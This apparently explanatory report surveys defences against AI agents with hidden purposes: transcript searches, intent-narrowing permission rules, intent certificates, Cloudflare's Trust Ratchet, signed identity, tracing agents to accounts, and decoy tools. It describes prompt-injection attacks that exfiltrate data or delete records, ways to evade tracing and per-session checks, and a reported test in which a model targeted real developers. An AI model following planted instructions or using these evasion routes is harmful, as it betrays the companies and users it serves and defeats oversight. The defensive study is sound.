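Malpedia's entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) links to a September 2026 report by Anthropic on the misuse of AI, tagged with 37 of the company's codes for threat actors. A longer list of published cases could reflect more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish, so its length alone does not show whether misuse has increased.

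Searching past transcripts can reveal incidents that were missed at the time, but the search itself may be incomplete. UK AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time of its August disclosure, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company found and scanned that set in August and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

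Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring for incidents that leave such signs. But a search that detects only half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. The four were also not a random sample, because Anthropic's earlier searches had already found them.

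Comparing two searches can sometimes help estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one search finds 20 cases and another also finds 20, with 10 in common. The second search found half of the first search's cases, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all cases. The total would then be about 40, of which the searches have found 30. But if another 100 cases look so ordinary that neither search can detect them, the overlap is still 10 and the estimate is still 40.

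## Access rules and evidence that do not depend on inferred intent

If some disguised sessions can evade every search, a company needs to limit the harm they can do. It can use access rules that allow or block the same actions no matter how innocent an agent looks.

### Intent may narrow authority but never widen it

An agent's authority is the set of resources it may use and effects it may produce. Fixed policy sets the upper limit on this authority. The safest way to use an agent's declared or inferred intent is to remove permissions for a particular task, never to add them.

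Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves this property for a system in which whoever starts a session declares its purpose in advance. The declaration, Ψ, lists the resources and types of action that the task needs, and the agent cannot change it later. Fixed policy gives the agent a scope, S. If R stands for a set of resources and A for a set of action types, the system accepts a declaration only when:

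R(Ψ) ⊆ R(S) and A(Ψ) ⊆ A(S)

It follows that, for every action a:

Admit(a, Ψ) ⇒ Admit(a, S)

Fixed policy already permits every action that the declaration permits. Any action the declaration permits uses a resource in R(Ψ) and has a type in A(Ψ). Since R(Ψ) is a subset of R(S) and A(Ψ) is a subset of A(S), fixed policy permits the action too. However, a declaration can leave out actions that fixed policy permits.

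Suppose the finance agent's controller declares a weekly cash summary that needs only account totals.

| Action | Fixed policy permits it | Declaration includes it | Agent may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read account totals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email the finance director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read invoice lines | Yes | No | No |
| Read payroll records | No | No | No |

Suppose the agent has run for a year without an alert and gives a persuasive reason for needing invoice lines. Under the narrowing rule, it still gets only account totals. If good behaviour could earn extra permissions, the controller might obtain the supplier prices this way. Looking legitimate may stop a monitor from removing permissions, but it does not add any beyond the declared scope.

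The controller therefore has a reason to declare a broader purpose instead. A "supplier audit" would justify reading invoice lines, which the fixed policy allows. The controller still couldn't access payroll records, but the rule is only as strict as the fixed policy and whoever approves declarations.

Muruaga's system also has an exception to the rule. Fixed policy can ban combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential records and then sending a message outside the company, but a declaration that explicitly authorises both actions can lift the ban. The proof covers resources and action types but not these combinations, so in this respect a declaration can widen what the agent may do. An agent or a planted instruction can't use the exception because the system fixes it before the session starts, but a dishonest controller who writes the declaration could. A company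 should therefore have someone other than the controller approve these exceptions.

The rule still lets an agent adapt to what it learns. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its existing permissions from information that would expand them. If an agent may send a report to a partner's contact, it can look up that contact in a trusted directory. If a document tells it to copy in somebody else, the agent needs separate approval because that would add a recipient.

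### How much fixed limits prevent

Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo by assuming that an attacker had already taken over the model. He inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, so the results didn't depend on whether the model could resist manipulation. The test covered 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack.

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
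|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing or creating things | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The banned combinations prevented most of the theft, while the declared purpose did most to prevent deletions and unwanted changes. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. For example, a user's request to add a calendar event justifies creating events, but the system doesn't check whether the agent creates the right one.

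This weakness is clearer on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 308 of 510 attacks meant to cause direct harm (60.4%) succeeded because each needed only one permitted action. The protection against theft was also fragile, since 39.9% of the theft attempts succeeded when Muruaga removed one banned pair from the list.

These attacks did not adapt to the system. Muruaga designed 23 adaptive ones himself, and the system blocked all but one, which read data in one session and sent it out in another. The system tracks combinations separately for each session, so it does not connect the two steps. A record shared across sessions could close this gap. Zhou and Zhang describe the same need for a shared record when enforcing spending limits, since two agents that are each allowed to buy one item can buy two between them.

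The restrictions also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed. Across 949 AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions. The checks added little computing time, with 99% of them taking less than a quarter of a millisecond.

### Intent certificates

Most users will not write a list of resources and actions every time they ask an agent for something. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* describes a system that derives these limits from the request and records them in an intent certificate. Suppose a user asks the finance agent to summarise this week's cash balances:

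1. The system accepts only the user's authenticated message as a trusted request. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory can inform its work but cannot authorise anything.
2. The system issues a short-lived certificate for that user and session. It permits reading and summarising this week's balances, and rules out changes and exports.
3. The system filters the list of tools before the agent sees it. The agent can see the balance reader but not the export tool, even though its ordinary credentials cover both.
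4. The system checks the expected effect of each tool call. If the agent uses the balance reader to request a full year of records, the call exceeds the certificate even though the tool itself is allowed.

When a call exceeds the certificate, the system refuses it or asks the user to clarify. When a call fits the certificate but is high-risk, the system can save it as a draft for a person to approve.

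The narrowing rule holds here too if every call goes through the system. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because the certificate must capture the request correctly and the system must not underestimate what a tool call will do.

The researchers first compared the system with and without certificates on 176 synthetic tasks, 102 of them benign and 74 attacks or ambiguous requests. They wrote the reference certificates themselves, so the comparison tested enforcement, not the ability to infer a purpose. Without certificates, the system failed on all 74 attack or ambiguous tasks because it either showed the agent a risky tool the task did not need or accepted a call that went beyond the request. With them, it failed on none.

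This result is weaker than it seems, because a system that shows the same tools for every request will fail this test whenever one of the risky tools is unnecessary. Neither version executed an unsafe action, because the underlying system already held risky changes for review.

The researchers then had language models write the certificates and plan the tool calls. Three open-weight models each attempted 34 tasks three times, for 306 trials. In the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system executed no unsafe actions but accepted 40 drafts that went beyond what the user had asked for. It accepted such drafts in 9% of these trials with Llama-3.3-70B, 24% with GPT-OSS-120B and 27% with Qwen3-Next-80B.

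These drafts had not changed anything yet, but each one takes up a reviewer's time, and a tired reviewer may approve it. In 24 cases, the agent tried to create an entry for more than the requested amount. In the other 16, misleading tool descriptions disguised a deletion as an ordinary new entry.

The certificates often reflected the general purpose of a task but not its details. In a separate test of 55 tasks, the models identified the right type of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right limits on resources only 18% to 58% of the time. An adversary who keeps the right type of action and changes only the amount or the record therefore has a good chance of producing an action that fits the certificate.

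It is unclear how much the certificates contributed to the absence of unsafe executions, because the researchers did not run the same models without them. The 198 trials also repeated the same tasks, so they provide less evidence than 198 different attacks would.

### What certificates cost in usefulness

The system did not directly complete any of the 108 benign trials. It produced a draft for review in 36 of them, asked for clarification in four and failed in the other 68. All but one of those failures came from malformed tool calls. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the figures are better evidence about this prototype than about certificates in general. But a company would still need people to review the drafts.

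Stricter checks would also reject more honest work. The researchers recalculated the results under two stricter sets of rules, without running the models again.

| Check | Excessive drafts accepted, out of 198 | Useful drafts accepted, out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 40 | 36 |
| Stricter limits on resources and effects | 15 | 15 |
| Stricter limits with standardised terms | 0 | 15 |

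The zero in the last row is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote these rules after examining the failures. They would need to test new attacks to find out whether the rules work more widely.

Certificates are most useful against outsiders, because an instruction that an outsider puts in an invoice cannot change the trusted request. They are much less useful against a dishonest controller, who writes that request. If the finance agent's controller asks for "cash payments by supplier, with every invoice line", even an accurate certificate will include the supplier prices, and only fixed policy can exclude them.

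### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a Cloudflare design intended to leave less for a monitor to judge. An agent's permissions depend on its task and the data it has already read, not on an inference about its purpose.

Each kind of task has a prewritten template that lists the permissions an agent can receive. When a task starts, the system gives the agent only the listed permissions that the person starting the task, the agent service and the data owners' rules all allow. The agent's credential expires by the time the task ends. A separate program called the harness runs the agent's tool calls and holds the key needed to use the credential, so the model never sees the key.

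The Trust Ratchet is a mechanism that can only remove an agent's permissions during a task. The company decides in advance which data is protected and which permissions the agent loses after reading it. When the agent requests protected data, the harness withholds it until every part of the system that enforces permissions has confirmed the new restrictions. If any part fails to respond, the agent does not receive the data.

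Silverlock gives the example of a nightly agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts the result to the finance team's channel. The agent may also contact the processor's support desk. The processor's report is protected, so before the agent can read it, the ratchet removes access to both the processor and the support desk. The agent then finds a planted instruction in a ledger to attach the full account history to a support case. It tries, but the harness blocks the attempt because the agent no longer has permission to contact the support desk.

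The agent cannot hide the account history in its report to the finance team either, because it never writes a free-text message. A trusted program posts a fixed form that contains only the reconciliation status and totals.

Silverlock accepts that inferred intent can inform a judgement about risk, but rejects it as the basis for enforcement because "an attacker can shape that signal". In the example, the planted text that changes the agent's actions could also change the agent's stated reasons for them, but not the fact that the harness has released protected data. The system's main log therefore comes from the programs that enforce permissions, not from the agent's account of its work.

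This is a sound reason to prefer the ratchet as a defence against planted instructions, although Silverlock reports no test of the complete design. The design also has practical drawbacks. An honest agent that needs to contact the processor after reading the report must do so in a newly authorised task. The design does not yet handle agents shared by people with different permissions. If one part of the system stops responding, the agent may have to stop work too.

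The form can also reveal too much. If a company includes a total for each supplier, and one supplier sent only one invoice that week, that total is the amount of the invoice. The company would have to decide which totals are safe to include before approving the form.

Good behaviour can still influence permissions in one way, through the changes to templates that the system suggests from its logs. These include wider permissions when repeated refusals seem to have prevented honest work. Silverlock notes that an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. A policy owner must therefore approve any change, and changes apply only to future tasks. If the dishonest controller is also the policy owner, that approval offers no protection.

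### What fixed scopes miss

Proponents of intent-based control reply that fixed scopes do not prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. Banerjee's retailer had this problem when its agent combined two legitimate permissions. In Senior Executive's *How to Secure Agentic AI With Intent-Based Controls*, Salodkar gives the hypothetical example of a procurement agent that is allowed to compare suppliers' quotes. Manipulated pricing information from an earlier task leads the agent to favour the wrong supplier, although its credential remains valid.

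Muruaga's results confirm that this gap is serious. The 308 harmful attacks that his system let through all used permitted actions, and many thefts succeeded because nobody had banned the missing pair. A fixed rule can prevent only what its author thought to exclude, whereas a monitor might flag an unusual action as unrelated to the user's request.

This is a good argument for adding a monitor when an outsider may have planted instructions. AlignmentCheck caught most successful attacks of this kind in Microsoft's test. A company can let such a monitor block or pause permitted actions but not approve forbidden ones.

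The argument is weaker when the controller is dishonest. Suppose the procurement agent's controller wants to favour a friend's company and tells the agent to give extra weight to fast delivery, which is that company's strength. The agent compares the quotes honestly under those instructions, so its actions and reasons both fit its declared purpose. Somebody who independently compares prices and delivery times might notice that the buyer is paying too much. This check would not require inferring the agent's intent, but someone other than the controller would have to decide how much fast delivery is worth.

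### Signed identity

Some evidence is harder for an adversary to shape because someone else controls part of it. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets a website check an agent's identity without relying on the agent's typing or browser settings. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the current working draft, dated 1 September.

The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature.

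A valid signature proves that someone with the private key matching the published public key signed the parts of the request it covers. As Meunier and Major state, it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to make the request. The draft also allows an agent to sign a statement of its intent, but the signature would not prove that the statement is true.

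The identity may also be less specific than a website needs. The draft proposes that the provider own the signing key, so thousands of controllers using the same browser agent could share one identity. A website could recognise the product but could not distinguish a controller who wanted a cash summary from one who wanted supplier prices, and blocking the identity would block every controller who shared it.

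Signed identity is mainly useful for recognising the same party over time. A website can link requests from one address, limit their number and remember past abuse without first agreeing a shared password with every agent provider. The provider has to protect and replace its keys, and the website has to fetch and check them, but neither task requires behavioural data about visitors.

An adversary can abandon an address with a bad record and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. A website could give new addresses less access until they have a record, but this would inconvenience honest newcomers and would not stop an adversary willing to wait.

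Signatures can also be reused. The draft requires a signature to cover the website's address, but covering the specific page or message is optional. Anyone who obtains a signature that covers only the address can attach it to a different request to that site until it expires, which the draft recommends should be within 24 hours. Covering more of the request reduces this risk, but the signature can then become invalid if another system rearranges the request on its way to the website.

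### Tracing an agent to its owner

An agent that refuses to identify itself may still use a language model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's reliance on a hosted model to trace it to the account that pays for the model.

An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive markers in content the agent will read. When the agent passes that content to its model, the markers enter the model vendor's logs. The investigator gives the vendor the markers and the approximate time, and the vendor searches for sessions that contain them. The investigator never sees other customers' sessions.

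The marker can be an invented reference number if the agent's controller is not trying to hide. A controller who is hiding can have another program rewrite everything before the model sees it, which would remove the number. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning and style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Any one of these is common, so the investigator secretly chooses several, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

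Each test below used five such markers. A match required four of them for web pages and hacking challenges, and three for conversations. In the targeted attack, the adversary knew the full list of possible markers but not which ones the investigator had chosen.

| What the agent read | Traced with no disguise | Traced after general rephrasing | Traced after targeted rewriting | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
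|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rephrasing did little to prevent tracing, except in conversations. Targeted rewriting defeated most traces in conversations, probably because a short message repeats each marker less often than a web page does.

That rewriting hinders the adversary's agent because the markers are part of the information it needs. In a separate test with nine markers, rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from conversations. In hacking challenges with six markers, it reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. An adversary could instead discard every message that might contain enough markers, but at one strict setting this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations.

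False matches are a greater problem when a vendor has many customers. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the search, a false match rate of 1.5% would produce 150 wrong sessions alongside the right one. When the search used nine markers and had to find six, the false match rate fell to 0.20%, or 20 wrong sessions, but the search traced only 79% of marked conversations.

The investigator could reduce wrong matches by repeating the search later with new markers and keeping only accounts that matched both times. At the original 1.5% rate, about two out of 10,000 accounts would be wrongly matched, and the investigator would still trace 93% of marked agents. These figures assume that all the accounts are active both times and that errors in the two searches are independent. Some customers may hold similar conversations every day and match repeatedly, so the vendor would still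 need to investigate before suspending anyone.

The detection rates for web pages and hacking challenges may also be somewhat too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more text in which to find matches. The false match rate for hacking challenges comes from only 150 sessions.

A correct trace identifies the account that made the model calls, but not who was using it or what they intended. Tracing does not work if the adversary runs a model on their own computers. It also depends on the right vendor keeping suitable logs and cooperating, and the investigator may have to ask several vendors to search. The investigator must also get the agent to read the markers, which is easy in a conversation but harder when the agent chooses where to go.

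Tracing adds little within a company that already knows who controls the finance agent. It is more valuable to an outside organisation that sees an attack but does not know whose agent is responsible. Hugging Face was in this position in July. Tracing could also make penalties more credible, since a dishonest controller has less to fear from detection if nobody can connect the agent to an account.

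### Decoys that no task needs

A company can also create files or tools that no legitimate task requires and watch for agents that use them. Ben Salem and Stolfo suggested using such files to detect human intruders. SC Media's *AI agents are already exploring your network*, a commentary by a security engineer, applies the idea to tools for AI agents.

For the finance agent, the company might add a tool that appears to export old supplier contracts. An agent preparing a cash summary has no reason to call it, but one following a planted instruction to look for secrets might. The company would then learn of the call before the agent reached any real contracts.

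Decoys are useful because honest agents should almost never use them. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a hidden purpose. If 20% of those runs use the decoy but only one honest run in 10,000 does, a call to the decoy raises the probability of a hidden purpose from 0.1% to about 67%. If one honest run in 100 uses the decoy out of confusion, the probability rises only to about 2%. A company should run many honest tasks with the decoy in place before treating its use as strong evidence.

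SC Media recommends a second stage because a single call to a decoy tool may come from a badly configured program. The tool returns a fake password or access token, and the company watches for any attempt to use it. An agent that called the tool by mistake may stop there, so an attempt to use the fake credential suggests that the agent is looking for further access. But an overeager agent might also try the credential to finish its task, so the company would still need to find out why the agent used it.

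According to the commentary, early decoys attracted calls within minutes, all from automated scanners and AI-driven programs. It does not include a count of these calls or a comparison with agents whose purpose was known. The calls show that programs will find decoys, but not how often their purpose is hostile.

Decoys are fairly easy to create, but somebody must keep them convincing and make sure that new tasks do not start to need them. An agent that the company has asked to list every available tool or inspect every ledger may have a legitimate reason to use a decoy. Decoys also conflict with tool filtering. A certificate hides tools that a task does not need, so the company would have to leave the decoy visible on purpose.

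Decoys fail against an adversary who has no reason to explore. The finance agent's controller may already know which ledger contains the supplier prices and which tools are fake. If the controller helped to build the system, secrecy offers little protection. An agent's failure to call a decoy is therefore weak evidence that it is honest.

### When the declared purpose is enough

The remaining gap is a controller whose hidden purpose needs only the permissions that the declared purpose justifies. If H is the set of permissions that the hidden purpose needs, and D is the set that the declared purpose justifies, the problem arises whenever:

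H ⊆ D

Suppose the weekly summary must list each supplier's prices so that the company can plan its payments. The controller needs the prices for the summary but also wants to give them to a competitor. A correct certificate includes the prices, and the agent does not need to touch a decoy or send anything outside the company. The agent's signature is valid, and tracing it would lead to a controller the company already knows. The controller gives the prices to the competitor after receiving the summary.

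Muruaga's system is not meant to prevent misuse that falls within both the agent's scope and its declared intent. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* similarly warns that a certificate does not prove people will use the resulting data properly.

The company can reduce the gap by making D smaller. If it can plan payments from the total due each day, it can leave individual prices out of the summary, and a controller who wants them must ask for something the task does not justify. If somebody needs the prices, the company can send them directly to that person and give the controller only a confirmation that the task has finished. Neither change would stop a controller whose job is to negotiate with suppliers, because that controller needs the prices.
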